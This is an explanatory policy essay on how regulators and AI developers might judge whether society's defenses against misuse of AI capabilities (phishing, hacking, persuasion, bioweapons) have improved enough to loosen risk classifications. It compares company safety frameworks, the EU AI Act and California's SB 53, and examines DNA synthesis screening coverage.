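# Measuring whether society's defenses have caught up with an AI capability

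## What it means for defenses to catch up with an AI capability

AI models can write convincing phishing mail, the fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over a password or sending money. As defenses improve, mail systems might filter out nearly all such messages before anyone reads them. Employees might log in with a physical key, so that a stolen password would not be enough to get in. Banks might hold suspicious transfers long enough to reverse them. If enough of this happened, a model with the same skill would cause far less harm than on the day of its release. Governments and companies that restrict AI models because of what the models can do therefore need a way to tell whether such a change has happened, and they need to decide how much evidence is enough to loosen the restrictions.

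A capability is something an AI system can do that could help cause harm, such as writing phishing mail or finding exploitable software flaws. A regulator or company gives the capability a risk classification, which determines the restrictions that apply. Many of those restrictions are model safeguards, which are protections built into or around the model, such as refusals, filters and access limits. A downgrade lowers the classification and loosens the restrictions while the capability stays the same. A company might also want a lower classification because its first tests overstated what the model could do, or because its filters have improved. Those can be good reasons, but neither involves the outside world becoming safer.

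### Changing the model or changing the world around it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interventions that modify a capability from interventions that adapt society to it. Capability modification covers decisions about which AI systems exist and who can use them, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output, releasing it in stages, or not building it. Societal adaptation takes those decisions as given and consists of changes in society that reduce the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building flood defenses. Measures of adaptation therefore need to account for changes in a capability's spread. If phishing losses fall in a year when an AI company also cut off half its users, some of the fall may be due to reduced access rather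 than adaptation.

Bernardi and colleagues expect capability modification to become less effective over time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. Rules that apply above a fixed level of capability would therefore bind smaller and smaller actors, perhaps someday individual citizens. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and small teams that have a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Safeguards that do hold also get in the way of good uses. For example, a filter that blocks questions about virology also blocks students and vaccine researchers.

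The framework describes harm as a causal chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal wants an arms manufacturer's secrets. A developer builds a general-purpose model that can write spear phishing emails, which are tailored to a particular person. The model becomes available to the criminal, who uses it to write messages to the manufacturer's staff. Someone falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's systems, which is the initial harm. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state that copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

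Adaptation can interrupt this chain at any of its last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and the state could threaten punishment, which Bernardi and colleagues count as avoidance because the threat works before the crime. Defense aims to keep the messages that do arrive from succeeding. The manufacturer trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspicious mail, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage if the criminal gets in anyway. The manufacturer could have planted false documents among the real ones, and governments could discourage people with hands-on knowledge from working for the foreign state, since blueprints are often of little use without it. For ordinary financial fraud, *Resilience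 and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, mentions remedies such as insurance and compensation for victims.

### Expected harm as a product

Avoidance, defense and remedy map onto a simple product:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defense lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy lowers the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals send a group of companies a million phishing messages a year, that one in a thousand succeeds, and that each success costs $5,000. Expected harm is $5 million a year. A new model then makes messages cheaper and more convincing, so criminals send five times as many and the success rate doubles. Expected harm rises tenfold, to $50 million. There are many ways to bring it back to $5 million. For example, policing might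 halve the attempts, better login methods might cut the success rate to a quarter of its new level, and faster recall of payments might reduce the average loss to $4,000. Together, these changes would return expected harm to $5 million without making the model any less capable.

Defenses can reasonably be said to have caught up when harm returns to its old level. A regulator could also accept somewhat more harm in exchange for the model's benefits, or insist on less. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools and models, should not replace any of these standards. If a rival publishes an equally good phishing writer, the first model's marginal risk drops to almost nothing, but losses stay at $50 million and no one is better defended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out a related problem in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review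 of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looked acceptable at the time.

The product simplifies in at least two ways. First, its terms are not independent, because criminals who succeed less often may send more messages or switch to easier targets. Second, a product of averages suits frequent, fairly small harms, like fraud, better than rare, very large ones. For a capability that might help someone start a pandemic, there may be almost no attempts in most years, but one success could do enormous damage. A modest error in the estimated chance of success then matters more than anything else in the calculation.

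### How long defenders have

Defenses take time to build, and restrictions on a model can provide some of that time. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why that time is limited. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching an existing level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a handful of very large developers, but one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less and less uranium as technology improved. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinizing anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

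Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner, who is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity, sketches some examples, including helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and stockpiling protective equipment against outbreaks. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, or start using it sooner by forecasting the capability earlier. People disagree about how strictly to limit access during the buffer. On Toner's account, though, the value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it, so a strict classification accomplishes little if nobody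 builds defenses while it lasts.

Toner does not promise the buffer will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators could be very slow to change. The argument also covers only misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

Recent estimates of the buffer range from about three to six months. They usually compare the best closed models, which companies run on their own servers, with the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose release nobody can undo. In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64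 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so any single reading depends on when it is taken. The research group Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026 and got four months, up from three in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, and not merely close enough that the difference could be noise. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which favors open models, gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

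These figures are for general ability, whereas a risk classification concerns a particular capability. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own tests. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organizations used different tests, so the later number doesn't show that the gap has widened again. For one hacking capability, the buffer has already run out. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found GLM-5.3 strong at building complete cyber exploits on its own, about five months after their employer, Anthropic, had announced the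 first model that could do so.

The true lag may be somewhat longer than the general figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. An unreleased model helps defenders only if its developer lets them use it or tells them what it can do. Costs keep falling after a capability has spread, which allows more attempts. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, it put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports an August 2025 finding by Epoch AI researchers that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier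 performance within a year or less.

A regulator should probably plan on three to seven months between a capability's first public appearance and the day anyone can download it. That leaves very little time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues observe that society took decades to put measures against smoking in place after its harms were widely understood. In many cases, society will still be adapting when the capability is widely available. Companies will then press for a downgrade, whether or not defenses have caught up, arguing that their own model adds no marginal risk.

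### Three kinds of evidence

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, implementing them and measuring whether they work. They would use the measurements to decide whether to expand, change or drop a defense. A regulator considering a downgrade needs the same measurements, but the stakes are higher because a mistake gives attackers what the restrictions had kept from them. The available measurements fall into three kinds.

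Coverage is the share of the relevant providers, accounts, systems or traffic that a defense reaches. It is usually the easiest measure to obtain. A mail provider, for example, can count the accounts that require a physical key. But coverage does not show whether the defense works, and a high figure can mislead even when it does. Suppose 90 percent of accounts are protected, and a phishing attempt succeeds 0.1 percent of the time against those and 2 percent of the time against the rest. An attacker who picks accounts at random succeeds 0.29 percent of the time. One who can tell which accounts are unprotected succeeds 2 percent of the time, the same as if the defense did not exist. Having fewer unprotected accounts limits large-scale fraud, but it hardly matters when an attacker needs only one account.

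Effectiveness under attack is how often a defense works against someone who is trying to get past it. Measuring it takes testers who know about the defense and can change their approach when they fail. A filter that catches 99 percent of last year's phishing mail may do much worse against a criminal who rewrites each message until it gets through. Even a good test measures the defense only against the attackers who took part, with their tools and budget, and a stronger model can make the result obsolete. If all 300 attempts in a test fail, the sample is still small enough that the true success rate could be as high as 1 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level), which would let through 10,000 of a million messages.

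Outcome data are records of harm that occurred, such as losses, breaches or incidents. They reflect the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage they cause together, including the effect of defenses that nobody thought to test. However, they make it hard to identify what caused a change in harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Some changes were to the car, such as seatbelts and crumple zones, and others were to its surroundings, such as speed limits and new attitudes to drunk driving. The total number of deaths doesn't show how much each kind of change contributed. Attribution is harder with AI because its role in a given harm is often indirect. Outcome data are also nearly useless for rare catastrophes. Ten years without an attack rule out, with 95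 percent confidence, only an annual probability above about 26 percent.

Restrictions also distort the record of losses. While a capability is tightly controlled, few attackers can use it, so low losses may be due to the control rather than the defenses. The regulator needs to know what would happen after a downgrade but only has data from before it. The release of a comparable open-weight model partly solves this problem, because attackers then have the capability however it is classified, and losses over the following months are a fairly direct test of the defenses. For capabilities that could kill large numbers of people, nobody would want to learn from actual losses, so the case for a downgrade would have to rest on the defenses' coverage and their effectiveness under attack.

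### How much of this evidence exists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts protective measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to future ones. Against cyberattacks, for instance, a second login factor helps with resisting, splitting a network into sealed segments helps with absorbing, and offline backups help with recovering. The first mainly lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and the other two lower the damage. In February 2026, the report judged current efforts overall to be "uneven and largely untested". It describes procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature and algorithms for detecting AI-generated content as still at an early stage. It finds little concrete evidence that most measures are effective in an AI context, and it warns that a measure that works in one language,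 region or income group may not suit another.

They also note that, for most AI risks, systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remain limited. Without a baseline, a regulator cannot tell whether losses have come back down. Limited funding is part of the explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million in seed grants for safeguarding societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is one of several causes it will support. Resilience benefits everyone, so any single company has a weak reason to pay for it, and AI developers bear only some of the losses when things go wrong.

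Outcome data, at least, may improve. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the effect. But developers can report only the incidents they find out about, and a company whose bookkeeper fell for a phishing message usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

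## How companies and laws lower a risk classification today

Four large AI developers publish their rules for restricting dangerous models: Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. None of these documents has a clause lowering a capability's risk classification because society has become better defended. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, have no such clause for model capabilities either. However, some of the texts let society's defenses count indirectly, and companies have loosened their rules for other reasons.

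*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it but leaves most of the contents to them, so it doesn't supply a rule about society's defenses if the companies have none.

### Three grounds for relaxing restrictions

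A company that wants to loosen the restrictions on an unchanged capability can argue that its model safeguards are better, that the marginal risk is low, or that society's defenses are better, and each argument needs different evidence.

Most of the detail in the frameworks concerns model safeguards. OpenAI has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and it does not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gathers evidence by testing its own product, measuring things such as how often experts get past the model's refusals or how many accounts a tester can open without detection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection, from isolated test environments during research to measures against misuse after release. Anthropic also relied partly on safeguards in the staged release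 of its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking. In such cases the safeguards make the release acceptable without changing the capability's classification.

A model has low marginal risk if people could do about as much harm with other companies' models. In the earlier phishing example, marginal risk was low even though losses stayed at $50 million a year and nobody was better defended. Every model on the market can have low marginal risk at the same time. Suppose two companies each offer a model that writes phishing messages without restriction, and losses would fall to $5 million if criminals had neither. Either company can correctly say that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, because criminals would switch to the other. Each model therefore has zero marginal risk, even though the two together account for $45 million in losses.

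Evidence that society's defenses have improved would have to come from banks, mail providers, hospitals and software makers. An AI company controls none of these organizations and usually has little data from them. It can test a filter in a week, but it would need years of records from other organizations to show that fraud had become harder. This may be part of the reason the frameworks contain so little about society's defenses.

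### How the thresholds treat attackers and defenders

Google builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A better filter can therefore make a model acceptable to release, but it cannot move the model below a level. Meta also assigns its risk rating before it adds mitigations, and OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses.

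The companies also need a baseline, because a model is dangerous only relative to what people could do without it. Google compares with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes people have nothing better than the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these keep a classification from falling as AI spreads. Meta's criteria also use a baseline without general-purpose AI. But its glossary defines uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, differently. The comparison group can use existing AI models, so the measured uplift shrinks as those models improve.

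The companies' risk thresholds account for society's defenses in different ways. A model reaches Google's threshold for hacking if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how well targets are defended, so on a literal reading, stronger defenses could take a model back below the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking includes automating attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", and what counts as reasonable will presumably change as security improves.

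Meta comes closest to measuring whether defenses have caught up. It first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent of them in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and requires no specific mitigations for catastrophic risk. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and tests it on realistic attacks. Meta would confirm that rating if, for example, the model completely broke into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alert from "standard defenses in place".

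Suppose companies adopt much better intrusion detection and Meta updates its test network to match. A model that used to break in unnoticed might now set off an alarm, and its rating could fall to moderate although its abilities had not changed. Better defenses would have caused the downgrade, even though Meta has no rule describing downgrades of this kind. But the test would show only how the model performs against the defenses Meta chose to install. It doesn't measure how widely those defenses are used, so it would miss the hospitals and small firms that still ran the old software, which attackers could target.

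### How much other companies' models count

The frameworks address marginal risk more openly than they address society's defenses. Google may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It writes that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, "then the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if comparable public models have weaker security. It does not commit to disclosing when it relies on either argument.

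Google also considers how often related harm has occurred and how severe it was. If the data suggest that few people try to misuse models of this kind, its safeguards "would not have to be so strong". This is the only place where Google explicitly lets something like outcome data reduce a requirement. A low number of attempts is weak evidence, though, if the models were hard to get or closely monitored.

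OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must also judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful rival. If that rival blocked 20 percent of harmful requests, OpenAI could in principle go from blocking 95 percent to blocking 25 percent. The reduction might also meet the condition about overall risk, because the rival would already have raised that risk.

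Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk of its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one company paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its policy now covers marginal-risk arguments, in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to an already high absolute risk from the industry's systems. When it relies on such an argument, it must compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the company's risk report.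 Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

Anthropic's version is the most useful to a regulator because it requires the company to report the absolute risk alongside the marginal one. A reader can then see when a model adds little danger but the world remains badly defended. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". That comes close to a fixed classification, because Anthropic could not loosen these measures in response to better vaccines or better screening of DNA orders without changing the policy itself.

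### Where the frameworks refer to society's defenses

Google's framework includes society's defenses among its reasons for how closely developers should guard a model's weights. For models that reach its hacking threshold, Google recommends a security level it calls 2+, on a scale from the research organization RAND. This level is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Foreign states might also try to steal such a model, but Google considers higher security probably unwarranted because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" if someone stole it. For harmful manipulation, Google cites the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse.

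These are forecasts of what society could do after a theft. Google gives no figures for how much the defenses cover, how well they work under attack or how much harm they have prevented. The forecasts also do not appear to change the recommendation much. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google stresses that some defenses are difficult to build but still recommends level 2+, reasoning that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

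OpenAI gave a more concrete argument in 2025 when it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its "tracked" categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, to its "research" categories, which have neither. It cited legal controls and physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialized equipment. Meta similarly regards access to materials, rather than expert knowledge, as the main bottleneck. These are real defenses outside the model, and they affected OpenAI's classification. But they existed long before the models did, so the change didn't reflect any improvement in them, and OpenAI offered no measurement of how well they work. It also argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is a reason to be uncertain about the risk rather than reassured.

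Anthropic includes one outside condition that would reduce a safeguard. Under its recommendations for AI that can automate research, developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves of model weights. This condition concerns the behavior of other AI developers, so making hospitals or power companies harder to attack, for example, would not satisfy it.

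Companies relaxed other rules after reconsidering the capability itself. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a certain level of autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It no longer believed that level required them, so reaching it now leads to more testing and faster preparation. In April 2026 Meta changed the consequence of a "high" rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The same revision made the rating easier to reach by requiring that a model contribute substantially to a catastrophe, rather than be uniquely necessary for one. Neither company cited better defenses in society.

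### How OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework is the most prominent case of a company removing a capability while citing society's role in managing it. Its first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in each category and could release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. It rated GPT-4o and o1, two models from 2024, medium for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release.

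Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, ended this. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path by which the capability could cause severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
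- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI concluded that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they fail. It may have been severity, because the harm from a manipulated election is hard to express in deaths or dollars, or immediacy, because influence campaigns often work slowly. It was probably not measurability, since the company had been testing models for persuasion for more than a year.

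The company also argued that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned its role in C2PA, a coalition that sets a standard for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse. But the need for societal solutions doesn't show that they exist, and the company offered no measurement of society's defenses, such as how many platforms label AI-generated content, whether the labels change what people believe, or how often influence campaigns succeed.

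Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune at the time that the change looked like a mistake because language models were growing more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, argued that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. If so, defenses that work for an average adult may not protect these groups. Neither critic offered measurements of harm, so the size of the risk remained unsettled.

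OpenAI has a reasonable case for its choice of tools. A single persuasive message often looks harmless, and a model that refused to write any would be useless for speeches and advertisements. A company that watches many accounts after release may be better able to notice a coordinated campaign. OpenAI made this argument in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. If this argument is right, monitoring deserves more effort than testing before release. That would not show that the danger has fallen, or that a company no longer needs a threshold for noticing when it has grown.

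The compliance document lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, among the systemic risks it covers. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability each for hacking, weapons and loss of control over AI. It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In the current version of Google's framework, a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. Google also calls its approach exploratory, but a model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before a general release. Both companies cited society's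 defenses without measuring them. Google did so to recommend against costlier security but kept its threshold, so it has a classification it could later lower on evidence, while OpenAI would first have to create one.

The fifth criterion leaves some room for society's defenses, because a harm that unfolds slowly no longer qualifies once somebody develops a feasible remedy. Meta uses nearly the same test and accepts that an outcome "might be removed" if it stops meeting the criteria. However, Meta ties such a removal to a better understanding of AI, and harms that people feel immediately would still qualify no matter how good the remedies became.

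OpenAI also set no condition for bringing persuasion back. A downgrade could include a reinstatement trigger, a condition set in advance that restores the stricter classification, such as a certain number of successful influence campaigns in a year. The compliance document says that when OpenAI accepts a systemic risk, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Those conditions could be a starting point for a trigger, but OpenAI does not promise to restore a classification automatically if they occur.

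### What the EU and California allow

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. When a provider notifies the European Commission of such a model, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons".

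A provider could offer better defenses as a new reason, but the Commission would have to judge it by the criteria listed in an annex to the Act. These criteria cover the model's size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, test results and number of users. None concerns how well the targets of misuse can protect themselves. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention foreseeable effects on public health and safety, so a provider could base an argument on that, but it probably wouldn't succeed.

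The Commission can also amend the computing threshold to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block such a change. The Act is concerned with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so an older model could lose its classification because newer ones have overtaken it, even though it would be as useful to a criminal as before. This is the same weakness that a marginal-risk argument has, since progress elsewhere in the industry can lower the classification even if society's defenses have not improved.

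Another part of the EU AI Act comes closer to taking society's defenses into account. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and lets the Commission remove a use that no longer poses significant risks. The Commission must consider, among other things, how much harm the use has already caused and whether existing EU law effectively prevents or minimizes the risk. Removing the use also must not reduce the overall level of protection. A regulator could adapt this structure for capabilities, but the current rules apply to particular uses. The protection the Commission must consider is also legal, so a technical defense such as a better mail filter would count only indirectly.

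By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which developers and models SB 53 covers. These definitions currently depend on computing power and the developer's revenue. The department considers technical developments, thresholds in other laws and standards, and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. The legislature then decides whether to act. This review could change which companies have to write a framework, but it does not rate individual capabilities.

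SB 53 lets companies set their own risk classifications. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could lower a classification because, say, phishing defenses had improved, as long as it published a justification. The law sets no standard of evidence for that justification, and no public body has to approve it in advance.

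Federal law could replace parts of this arrangement. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz criticized how much state law a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override. The draft is a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal proposal. If Congress overrode SB 53, California's yearly review could disappear, though a federal review clause could replace it. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date, would be a poor substitute because the restrictions would lapse whether or not defenses had improved.

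### Who decides, on what evidence and how often

| Rule | Who decides | Main evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Internal governance bodies | Capability tests, safeguards, other public models, past incidents | Framework review at least yearly |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse decisions | Capability tests, safeguards, rivals' releases | Framework review at least yearly |
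| Anthropic | The chief executive and a responsible officer; the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Capability tests, safeguards, competitors' models | Risk report every three to six months |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Capability tests, safeguards, comparable models | Framework review at least yearly |
| EU AI Act (designated models) | The European Commission | The model's technical features, test results and users | On request, at least six months after a decision |
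| SB 53 (definitions) | The California legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Technical developments, other standards, public input | Recommendations every year from 2027 |

At all four companies, the people who decide whether to lower a classification work for an organization that would gain from looser restrictions. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the safety group that advises it, and can decide without them. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review its risk reports, but it requires a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers models that cross the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. None of the companies commits to asking a bank, a hospital or a public health agency whether defenses have improved.

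Yearly reviews are also slow compared with the adaptation buffer, which recent estimates put at three to seven months, so a capability could appear and become freely downloadable between two reviews. Companies can revise their rules sooner, and a new danger may prompt them to. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing costs. Costs of that size give a company a reason to seek a lower risk classification as soon as it can defend one.

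## DNA synthesis screening

All four company frameworks restrict models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the worry is about people with little training. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. But even a novice with excellent instructions needs materials and a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), which describes where AI developers agree on biological risk, accepts that information alone may not be enough and says that judgments of real-world feasibility should consider protections along the whole supply chain, many of which are unrelated to AI.

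The companies that make DNA provide one of these protections. A researcher who wants to study a gene sends its sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it within days. Before building it, the supplier can screen the order with software that looks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds one, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material, and they can refuse the order or report it. Official control lists are not organized by sequence, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains, so the industry has had to build its own database of sequences to flag.

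*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a June 2026 strategy from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and only a few providers make complex genes. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* adds that screening matters more as AI gives more people access to biological expertise.

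Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, is more cautious. She worries that a focus on synthetic DNA leaves other routes open, because scientists can also alter DNA without making it from scratch (comments reported in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article on new US rules). Even perfect screening would therefore not remove all the risk, but it would remove a large part if IFP is right about how many routes depend on synthesis.

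### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

The often-repeated figure that screening covers about 80 percent of the market dates to November 2009, when five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking orders and customers. The consortium's announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put the founders' combined share of worldwide gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent. Bionity's version, published under the same title, attributes the estimate to the companies themselves.

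The 80 percent figure is now 17 years old, and its meaning has changed. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009), published the day after the announcement, already described it as a share of the synthetic DNA market. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that suppliers screen around 80 percent of orders. IFP uses the same number for the share of commercial providers that would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, turn that into a goal: by 2030, more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers. Because these percentages measure different things, readers could easily conclude by mistake that the industry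 met the 2030 goal in 2009.

Screening coverage can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by capacity, orders or companies. Suppose a market has 50 suppliers, the five largest have 80 percent of the capacity, and only those five screen. Coverage is then 80 percent by capacity and 10 percent by number of companies. The share of capacity describes what happens to a typical order, but the share of companies is a better guide to how hard it would be to find a supplier that doesn't screen.

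The 2009 figure also doesn't account for screening by suppliers outside the consortium. Some of them may have screened, in which case coverage was already higher than 80 percent. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the consortium has grown from 5 members to 34, but we can't tell their share of today's market from the number of members. A worldwide average also doesn't show which countries have suppliers that skip screening.

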